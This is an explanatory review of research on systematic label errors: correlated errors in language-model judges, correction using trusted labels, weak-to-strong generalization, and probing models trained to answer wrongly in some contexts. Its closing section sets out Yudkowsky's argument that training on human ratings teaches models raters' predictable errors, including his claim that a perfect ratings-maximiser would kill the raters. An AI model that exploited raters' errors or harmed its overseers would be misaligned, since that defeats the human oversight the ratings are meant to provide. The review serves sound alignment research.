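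Shared errors are common among language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The reference answers for the 1,000 items were majority votes of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

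k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On three such datasets and a test of preferences between responses, Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even with access to the correct answers. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But in Kohli's simulation, differences in difficulty between items explained only 7% of the gap on the main dataset, or 13.5% when items were divided more finely by difficulty.

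Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that when reviews share a persistent bias, the usual way of updating on them, which treats them as independent, can make us arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. (This Yang did not lead the work on Bayes-label transition matrices.) For example, suppose half of all labels are correct and reviewers approve 90% of correct labels but only 30% of wrong ones. If their reviews are independent, each approval triples the odds that a label is correct, so five approvals raise the probability to 99.6%. But if a fifth of the wrong labels come from a bias that the reviewers share, and they approve 90% of those too, five approvals raise the probability to only 83%, and further approvals can't raise it above 83.3%.

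The JABER method keeps both explanations open and may switch to another source of evidence, such as a fresh label or an arbitrator, when more reviews can't distinguish them. However, it requires advance knowledge of how the bias affects each source.

Consistency checks can expose some shared errors without true labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of language models opposite claims, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", exactly one of which was true. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models agreed on were false, and the check could certify at least 11% as false without labels. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A company could do something similar by showing its screeners the same CV under different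 names, but this would miss a bias against, say, career breaks.

Choosing more varied annotators may help less than choosing more accurate ones. If two annotators wrongly accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

e₁e₂ + ρ · √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the probability that both accept a false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing the error rates to 15% while keeping ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activations and found that pairing models from different developers reduced the correlation by about 0.1. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activations and rose from 8.4%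 to 8.9% with another.

### Estimating flip rates from trusted labels

Im and Grigas concluded from their lower bound that learning from noisy labels requires either clean examples or strong assumptions. An employer could get clean examples by hiring a few applicants at random, regardless of what the screener thinks of them, and seeing how they perform. It could then use these trusted labels in several ways.

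Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, use them to estimate flip rates:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data to predict the probability of each observed label.
2. For each class, take the trusted examples that belong to it and average the network's predictions. The averages form that class's row in a table of flip rates.
3. Train a second network to predict clean labels. On untrusted examples, convert its predictions into predicted observed labels with the table before calculating the loss. On trusted examples, use the ordinary loss.

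Using a small set of trusted labels to correct for wrong ones can work even when most labels are wrong. In one test, researchers changed CIFAR-10 labels to another class at rates from 0% to 100% and kept 5% of the data as trusted. Averaged over all the rates, the error was 6.6% with correction, 53.3% without it, and 39.6% for a network trained on the trusted examples alone.

The method assumes that one table fits every input. Suppose a tenth of good candidates have the CV in case 3, and the screener judges all other applicants perfectly. The average flip rate for good candidates is then 6%. Correcting the observed rate of 0.40 gives 0.40/0.94, or 0.43, so the company would still reject everyone with that CV. A separate table for each kind of CV would fix this, but each would need its own trusted examples.

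Step 2 also assumes that the observed label carries no information about the clean one beyond what the input provides. This is reasonable if the screener sees only the CV, but not if the screener also interviews people. In case 4, where the observed label depends on the clean one, the network would predict an acceptance rate of 49% for both good and weak applicants, although the screener accepts 70% of the good ones and none of the weak ones. If the screener had also labeled the trusted applicants, the company could avoid this problem by counting the errors.

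The correction helped less with more realistic errors. Hendrycks and colleagues generated labels from a partly trained image classifier, and only 40% of them were correct. With 1% of the data trusted (about 500 images), the correction reduced the error from 28.3% to 26.9%. With 10% trusted, the error fell from 25.9% to 19.2%. The researchers suggest that the classifier's labels had little bias, which would explain why training without correction did so well.

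### When most of the data are unreliable

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, assume much less about the errors. In their semi-verified model, an unknown share α of the data is a random sample of genuine examples, and the rest can be anything, including examples that an adversary has chosen. The learner proceeds in two steps:

1. Use the untrusted data to produce a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth.
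2. Use the trusted examples to choose from the list.

The list can be short because only a few very different answers can each have support from a share α of the data. If five screeners handle randomly assigned CVs and only one is fair, α is 0.2, and the list might contain one rule for each screener. The number of trusted examples needed to choose from m answers is roughly proportional to the logarithm of m, so a list of 100 needs only about twice as many as a list of ten.

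Case 3 also fits the model, with α = 0.4, as long as no flip rate elsewhere exceeds 60%. About 40% of the case 3 applicants have correct labels, and adding a suitable selection of correctly labelled applicants from outside case 3 would make a representative sample. The landed aircraft don't fit, because all of them had the wrong label, so no selection could represent them correctly.

The guarantee is weak in practice. When estimating an average, the error can be as large as the spread of the data divided by √α, up to constants and logarithmic factors. With α at 0.2, that is more than twice the spread, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced lists of answers that were too inaccurate, so the final choice was inaccurate too, and it studies how to make the lists more accurate. The trusted examples must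 also fall where the candidate answers differ, so a handful of random ones will rarely distinguish two rules that disagree on 2% of inputs.

### Correcting an average

Sometimes the company only needs one number, such as the share of group B applicants who would do well. Prediction-powered inference, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines a large set of model predictions with a small trusted sample:

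estimate = average prediction − average of (prediction − truth) in the trusted sample.

The screener's labels can replace the predictions. Suppose half of group B's applicants are good and the screener rejects 30% of those. Of the screener's 10,000 labels, 35% are positive. In a random trusted sample of 500, the company finds 75 good applicants whom the screener rejected, or 15%. The estimated share of good applicants is 35% + 15% = 50%, with a 95% margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The 500 trusted labels alone would give a margin of 4.4 points, and reaching 3.3 points without the screener's labels would take about 900 trusted labels.

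The calculation makes no assumption about the form of the errors. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions make the interval wider, but it remains valid. An extension, *PPI++* (2023), gives the predictions an adjustable weight, so the result is essentially never worse than using the trusted labels alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.73, which reduces the margin to 3.1 points.

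Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that limits how many trusted labels this can save. If the model used as a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

The trusted sample must come from the same population as the rest of the data, which is a serious problem in hiring. If the company can check only the people the screener accepted, it will find no errors, because this screener never accepts a weak candidate. The predictions must also come from a model that was not trained on the trusted sample.

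The same approach works for medians and for linear and logistic regression coefficients, so the company could use it to fit a simple model. But the company can't tell from a correct average which applicants the screener misjudges.

### A few good labels and many cheap ones

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between weak and correct labels when training a language model to answer yes-or-no questions. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, provided weak labels at a notional $0.10 each, and correct labels cost $1. A larger model, Llama-3 8B, trained first on weak labels and then on correct ones for different questions. The table shows the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three sets of questions.

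| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On the smallest budget in the table, it was best to buy only weak labels, because the money bought too few correct ones to train on. On the largest budget, it was best to buy only correct labels. In between, a mixture did best, and at $257 the best mixture was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 130 correct ones.

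More capable models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what the 70B version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten. Mallen and Belrose think training on these tasks mainly teaches a model to report what it already knows. If so, the results may not apply to questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

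The experiment measured average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the correct labels repaired the weak model's systematic errors or just improved performance elsewhere.

### How many trusted labels fall where they are needed

Suppose the disagreement region contains 2% of all CVs and the company buys trusted labels for 500 CVs chosen at random. It can expect about ten of them to be from the region, though it could easily get as few as five or as many as sixteen.

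If the region is like case 3, ten trusted labels are plenty for a company that knows which region to sample. All ten applicants turn out to be good, which would have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening if half or fewer of such applicants were good. If the region is like case 4, ten labels are too few, because there is a 5% chance that most of them are negative and a 10% chance of a tie. A standard test would need about 50 labels from the region to have an 80% chance of showing that the true rate is above one half. Getting those 50 by random sampling would take about 2,500 labels.

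Adding the trusted labels to the training data without extra weight achieves very little. If the company has 50,000 biased labels, 1,000 of them are in the region. In case 3, 400 of these are positive and 600 are negative, so adding ten trusted positives changes the count to 410 against 600. Each trusted label would need a weight of more than 20 to reverse the majority.

Trusted labels are not much better for choosing between two finished models. A model that follows the correct rule and one that follows the biased rule differ only on the ten applicants in the region. In case 4, the correct rule is expected to classify about seven of these applicants correctly and the biased rule about three, a difference in accuracy of 0.8 percentage points on the whole sample.

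### Choosing where to look

Targeted sampling can considerably reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the company can divide its CVs into 50 kinds of equal size, so that each kind gets about ten of the 500 random labels. It flags a kind if the screener usually rejects such applicants but at least six of the ten turn out to be good. This rule would flag case 3 every time and case 4 about 85% of the time. If only 30% of applicants of every other kind were good, it would also wrongly flag two or three kinds. Buying another 50 labels for each flagged kind would settle nearly all of these cases, for a total of about 660 labels instead of 2,500.

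This only works if the division happens to separate the affected CVs from the others. Bai and colleagues found the mislabeled leather jackets by grouping similar photographs. A company could group CVs the same way, but the groups might not match the bias.

Uncertainty sampling, a common alternative, requests trusted labels for the inputs on which a model's prediction is closest to 50%. Mallen and Belrose tried this for the second stage of training. At $257 it raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference within the margins of error, and it made no difference at the other budgets. Uncertainty sampling would be good at finding case 4, where the observed rate is 0.49. But it would miss whales if every whale had the label "fish", because a model trained on those labels would be confident about them. Sampling where annotators disagree would also miss them, because the annotators would all agree.

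### Trusted labels that share the bias

Trusted labels often come from more careful or more senior people, who may have the same bias as everyone else. Suppose the company in the averaging example can't observe how applicants perform, so it asks a panel of managers to judge the 500. The true share of good applicants is 50%.

| Panel | Estimated share of good applicants | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
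| Makes no errors | 50% | ±3.3 points |
| Repeats half of the screener's errors | 42.5% | ±2.5 points |
| Repeats all of the screener's errors | 35% | ±0.9 points |

As the panel repeats more of the screener's errors, the estimate becomes less accurate but appears more precise. The other methods fail in similar ways. If the panel repeated every error, a table of flip rates would show that the screener never errs, and the semi-verified learner would choose the biased rule from its list. In Mallen and Belrose's procedure, the second stage of training would reinforce the errors from the first.

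Random errors in the trusted labels cause a different problem. Afrin and Shihab show that if a company measures several judges against one imperfect reference, the reference's errors look like an error that all the judges share. If the judges' shared error has variance 4 and the reference's error has variance 9, the measured shared variance is 13. They propose using two references whose errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The covariance between the errors measured against one reference and those measured against the other is then 4, the correct value.

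Two panels of managers would probably not meet that condition. Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact automatic check and a separate judge. For a sales job, the company might compare revenue with colleagues' ratings. But an objective record can be biased too. If managers give some employees better sales territories, revenue will understate how good the others are.

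## Do strong models copy the systematic errors of a weaker supervisor?

When one model labels data for another, its errors are seldom random. If the labelling model always gives the same input the same label, every observed class probability is 0 or 1, and the observed-optimal classifier is the labelling model itself. If each input also has only one correct label, every input the model mislabels is in the disagreement region. With unlimited data, ordinary training should therefore copy the labelling model exactly, including its errors.

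A capable pretrained model usually becomes more accurate than the weaker model that labeled its data. It copies some of the weaker model's errors and corrects others, depending largely on how easily it can predict them.

### Training GPT-4 on a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. The experiment had four steps:

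1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of a dataset.
2. Have it label the other half.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
4. For comparison, fine-tune the same larger model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

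If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student recovers half of the gap.

Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely between tasks. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

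### What the students copied

Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 80%. At least 10 points of that agreement must be on inputs the supervisor gets wrong, so the student copies at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. This suggests that a small model's errors are hard for a large model to predict, at least from limited data.

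When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student first learned the task and then learned to predict the supervisor's labels. It can't have been memorising individual examples, because it had not yet seen any of them twice.

Early stopping helps with this, but finding the best point to stop requires correct labels, which a real user of the method would not have. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and about 10 points more than stopping when agreement with the weak labels peaked. On the preference task, the gain over training to the end was about 5 points.

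### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also changed the loss so that the student could overrule its supervisor. For a yes-or-no question, the student's training target becomes

(1 − α) · w + α · h,

where w is the supervisor's probability of "yes" and h is the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at 0 and rises to 0.75 for the largest students over the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards "yes", the target ends up at 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The cut-off for rounding makes half of each batch a "yes", which suits these datasets because their classes are balanced.

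With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with its supervisor less often, mainly because it copied fewer mistakes. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training.

The confidence loss resembles the relabelling in DivideMix, since it partly replaces suspicious labels with the student's own predictions. It works when pretraining has already made the student's predictions better than the supervisor's. If the student shared the supervisor's error from the start, the loss would reinforce it.

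More conventional remedies for label noise did little in preliminary tests. Training only on the examples the supervisor was most confident about (the top 5% to 20% in each class) helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. A loss designed to tolerate wrong labels did not help either.

### Errors that are easy or hard to predict

Burns and colleagues simulated several kinds of supervisor error to find out which ones students copy. In one experiment, both models were linear classifiers on features that a language model had computed for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used them all, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. It copied most of the errors and hardly improved on the supervisor. When the team instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the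 supervisor's, the student was far more accurate than its labels.

A third version randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student's accuracy was close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips. The student had averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

The team then fine-tuned full language models on labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error, and the results varied widely. When the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

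In the most extreme test, the team added the supervisor's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". The student could then copy the supervisor just by reading this sentence. It recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% without the sentence. With the confidence loss, it recovered 4.6% on average, with a wide margin of error, compared with about 80% without the sentence.

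If a weak model rejects every CV with a career break, a strong model could easily copy the error because it can readily tell which CVs have one. The strong model would find the errors much harder to predict if the weak model instead misjudged scattered CVs because it reads complicated sentences badly.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about future models. Models trained on human writing may predict human errors much better than GPT-4 predicted a small model's errors. The student models may also have seen similar questions and answers in pretraining, which would make their knowledge unusually easy to bring out.

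An experiment with photographs partly addresses the second concern. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, labeled photographs to train a linear classifier on features from DINO, a network that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, the student classifier 64.2%, and the same classifier trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student therefore recovered about 42% of the gap, even though DINO had seen no correct labels in pretraining.

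Students can also make confident errors where their supervisor is unsure. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues looked for such cases in four training pipelines on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. The strong model's variance was the best predictor of these errors, ahead of the dependence between the two models' errors. Checking only for copied errors would therefore miss some of the harm.

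### Why a student can correct its supervisor

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes two ways a student can do better than its labels. It can correct wrong labels, and it can extend correct ones to inputs the supervisor did not label.

Their example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and not at all otherwise. Suppose a review praises an "incredible" film, and a paraphrase of it mentions that the hero survives a "horrible" storm. The rule labels the review correctly and the paraphrase wrongly. A student that gives paraphrases the same label cannot match both. If the rule labels most such reviews correctly, the student matches more of its training labels by giving both the correct label.

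The theory calls inputs such as paraphrases neighbours. It requires expansion, which roughly means that any large enough set of correctly labeled inputs has neighbours among a sizeable share of the mislabeled ones. A number c measures how strong this connection is. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, the main bound for one class simplifies to

true error ≤ disagreement with the supervisor + α · (1 − 3c/2),

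where α is now the supervisor's error rate in that class, which must be below one half. Suppose that α is 20% and the student also disagrees with 20% of the labels. With c at 0.9, its true error is at most 13%, so it must have corrected some labels. With c at 0.5, the limit is 25%, which guarantees no improvement. The theorem also covers students that sometimes treat neighbours differently, at the cost of a looser bound.

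Lang and colleagues tested this on real film reviews, using a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a language model that represents sentence meaning. The table covers reviews that the rule labels and shows the student's worst result from five training runs.

| True class | Rule's error rate | Measured c | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
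| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference. However, the measured values of c may be too high because they come from a heuristic search.

The student misclassified at most 16% of the negative reviews and 29% of the positive reviews that the rule left unlabeled, clearly better than guessing. Generalizing beyond the labeled examples also has limits. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average but did no better on the hardest puzzles than before training.

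### Why simple errors get copied

A student that only counts words can reproduce the film-review rule perfectly by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible". It then corrects none of the wrong labels and learns nothing about the unlabeled reviews. A classifier on SentenceBERT features can't easily isolate those two words, so it relies more on the overall sentiment.

A student can therefore copy an error easily when a simple feature of its representation distinguishes the inputs where the error occurs. It can then fit the wrong labels while still fitting the correct ones. This explains why the errors on long questions spread so quickly.

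Expansion often fails when errors are concentrated on one kind of input. If a supervisor labels every whale as a fish, for example, a whale's closest neighbours are other whales with the same wrong label. A student could still correct the error if its features placed whales closer to dolphins than to fish and made whales and dolphins hard to separate. But better features usually make them easier to separate.

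Another line of theory measures how much a student gains from being unable to copy its supervisor. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* defines misfit as the average squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's predictions.

 This 2024 paper proves that, under squared loss,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

provided that the best rule is among those the student can represent. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The student picks the rule closest to the supervisor's among those it can represent, and the part of the error that no such rule can reproduce disappears. If it can fit the weak labels perfectly, the misfit is zero and so is the guaranteed gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result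 to classification with the usual log loss.

A student's improvement over its teacher can be large in favourable conditions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which a wider student learns from a narrower teacher. For one simple type of target, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to about a hundredth. For other targets and stopping times, the improvement is smaller or absent. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier theories all give the student some advantage over its teacher, such as more capacity, different regularisation or early stopping.

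### Beating the supervisor is not the same as reaching the right answer

A strong model can outperform its weak supervisor and still never reach the right answer, however much data it has. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove this for two common methods in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. Weak training fits the strong model to the weak labels. Label refinement shows the strong model some weak answers as examples and has it write new answers, which then serve as training data.

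In their model, a hidden concept determines how a language model answers, for example carefully or carelessly. The main assumptions are:

- The inputs are the same before and after the desired training, and so are the strong model's answers under each concept. Only the frequencies of the concepts change.
- The learner can sample from the untuned strong model and see the weak model's answers on the target task. It never sees the concept or a correct target answer.
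- The weak model's answers have a bias that the strong model does not know exactly.
- The general form of each distribution is known, but not its parameters.

Suppose a strong model scores 10 when it answers carefully and 0 when it answers carelessly. Before tuning, it is careful half the time and averages 5. A weak model always tries to be careful but averages 8 because it is less capable. The goal is a strong model that is always careful and averages 10.

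In this analysis, weak training fits a compromise between the strong model's original answers and the weak labels, so it ends up between 5 and 8. With refinement, the strong model writes its own answers and only has to infer the concept from the examples. If the examples suggest the careful concept with 90% probability, the model averages 9, which is better than the supervisor but below 10. Collecting more weak labels does not close the gap if the number of examples per prompt stays the same.

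Neither method is statistically consistent, meaning that its estimate does not converge to the right answer as data accumulate. Somerstep and colleagues also construct a procedure that is consistent in their model, but they call it idealised and say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

Their experiment on school mathematics problems fits the theory. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not learn to reason better from weaker models' answers, and refinement did less well than training on a capable model's answers. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), which introduced a simpler version of the theoretical model, also found that the student learned to copy the weak model's mistakes. These results are compatible with the gains Burns and colleagues found, since their students also stayed well below the ceiling on many tasks.

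### Learning when to trust the supervisor

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use a form of sample removal that learns from correct answers what the supervisor's errors look like:

1. Have the weak model answer questions with known answers, and record which of its answers are right.
2. Train a small network, the trust function, to predict this from the weak model's internal activations at the end of each answer.
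3. Have the weak model answer new questions, and keep the answers with the highest predicted chance of being right.
4. Train the student on those answers.

CORES2 treats a label as suspect when it conflicts with the common pattern, whereas a trust function can in principle reject a label that follows the pattern, because it has been given correct answers to related questions.

The table shows accuracy for some of the pairs tested. Within each row, all the trained students received the same number of examples. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

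| Task | Supervisor and student | Untrained student | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | OLMo2, 1 and 13 | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3, 0.6 and 14 | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths | Qwen3, 1.7 and 8 | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2, 1 and 13 | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
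| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6 and 14 | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The team measures each method's improvement over the untrained student as a percentage of the improvement from training on correct labels. For filtered labels, this ranges from 76% to 110% in these rows. These percentages are not comparable with those of Burns and colleagues, who measure improvement over the supervisor. Using the untrained student as the baseline makes even unfiltered labels look good, at 84% in the maths row, where filtering added only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy.

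In the last row, filtered weak labels beat correct ones because the trust function selected better puzzles, while the students with correct labels trained on a random selection. Training on the selected puzzles with the dataset's correct moves gave 43.6% accuracy, almost the same as with the weak model's moves. The selected puzzles were easier on average, but random puzzles of matching difficulty gave only 35.9%, so difficulty does not explain the gain for this student.

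The gains grew when each student became the supervisor of the next larger model. At the end of this chain, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 48.2% of the chess puzzles with filtering and 39.1% without it.

Training a trust function requires correct labels for a similar task. The function worked across datasets with the same format, but less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. If the labels assumed to be correct contain the supervisor's bias, the function will learn to score the biased labels as reliable. The experiments measured overall accuracy, so they do not show whether filtering removes errors concentrated on one kind of input.

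The team's method for choosing a cut-off uses a few correct labels from the target task to keep the estimated share of wrong labels, plus a safety margin, below a limit. With a limit of 10%, it kept 16% of the labels. This method, too, could leave errors that are all on the same kind of question.

Agreement between supervisors is a weaker substitute for correct labels. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) use it in *DC-W2S* to train a model that checks individual steps of biological reasoning. They score each step by how much several automatic labellers agree on it, and by how much they agree on the 20 most similar steps. Like other measures of agreement, these scores can't detect an error that all the labellers share.

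### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

Since students filter out some errors and copy others, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for squared loss and students that are linear in their labels, such as a linear classifier on fixed features. In the simplest case, the student reproduces the part of the labels that its features can represent and drops the rest. Then

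student's error = error with clean labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent.

In their example, the supervisor's average error is 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise if the supervisor's error had two components, of sizes 4 and 1, and the student's error with clean labels were 2. The student's error would then be 2 + 1 = 3 if it could represent only the small component, and 2 + 4 = 6, higher than the supervisor's, if it could represent only the large one.

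Even unlimited unlabeled data can't determine which supervisor to use. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that are consistent with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students. Under one, training on the first supervisor's labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25. Under the other, it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. The best mixture of the two supervisors also changes, from 5/8 of the first and 3/8 of the second in one case to 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. Without clean labels, any procedure for predicting whether training will raise or lower the error will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

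Relatively few clean labels may be enough, because they are needed only to weight the supervisors. With m supervisors and n clean labels, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most about (m − 1)/n times a constant that depends on the spread of the labels. With five supervisors, 400 clean labels and a constant of 1, this bound is 0.01. The bound does not depend on the number of features the student uses. However, Li and Cai show that a random sample of clean labels can miss rare but important kinds of input.

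In simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors were structured and 0.70 when they had no particular structure. It is unclear how often accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value in practice, because all the experiments used synthetic data and fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear in the labels.

### Do models trained to be wrong still represent the right answer?

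A student model that gives its supervisor's wrong answers may still contain information about the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this by training language models to make systematic errors. The training label was correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the question, but followed a plausible but wrong rule when "Bob" appeared. For addition problems, for instance, the Bob labels marked a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

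The team trained 96 such models, one for each combination of eight language models and twelve datasets. They then trained probes to predict the correct answers to Alice's questions. The probes are simple linear classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The team then applied them to Bob's questions, where the model's output followed the wrong rule.

The probes mostly kept giving the correct answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, measured by how well the probes' scores ranked true statements above false ones. When the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, the best method recovered 75%. A separate detector trained only on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

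Probes on the middle layers tended to match the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong output. Probes trained without correct answers did worse, especially when they were fitted to all the questions instead of just the easy ones from Alice.

These models' training included correct answers in Alice's contexts, so representing the truth still helped them fit the training data. A student that sees only a biased supervisor's wrong labels for some kind of input lacks this advantage and has only what it learned in pretraining to rely on.

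Burns and colleagues ran a test without this advantage, fine-tuning models on weak labels only and then fitting a linear classifier to their final activations with correct labels. The classifier's average accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the original model and 82% for fine-tuning on correct labels throughout. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to extract with a linear classifier. Similarly, when Bai and colleagues mislabeled whales as fish, retraining the last layer recovered most of the lost accuracy, though this final step required correct labels in both experiments.

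## What follows from systematic human error for AI systems trained on human judgement?

Developers train AI assistants partly on human ratings. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the assistant to give answers with high predicted ratings. A rating is an observed label, and the clean label is whether the answer is actually good. Researchers disagree about how much harm the difference causes.

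### The argument from regular errors

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed his reasons for expecting powerful AI to kill everyone. One is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of what a rater will say includes the rater's mistakes, so a model that learns the ratings well learns the mistakes too. Yudkowsky also makes the stronger claim that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters.

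With unlimited data, the claim about learning is correct. Where raters usually give the wrong answer, as in case 3, ordinary training approaches that wrong answer. The dispute is over how far this holds in real training, which uses limited data and often stops early, and how much damage the copied mistakes would do.

### Learning from mostly random labels

The usual reply is that neural networks cope with far worse labels than human ratings. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added up to 100 randomly labeled ones for each. Some random labels were correct by chance, so the correct label was always more common than any single wrong label. The table shows the noisiest setting for each dataset and the best network's accuracy on clean test labels.

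| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Share of correct labels | Share of each wrong label | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (correct class among the top five guesses) |

The team also tried uneven errors on MNIST, with 20 random labels per clean one. They made some wrong classes more common than others, including the classes that a network most easily confuses with the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to the level for evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one.

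In all these tests, the errors could depend on an image's class but not on anything else about the image. The correct label was the most common one in every class, so the disagreement region was empty. The wrong labels should therefore only have increased the amount of data needed.

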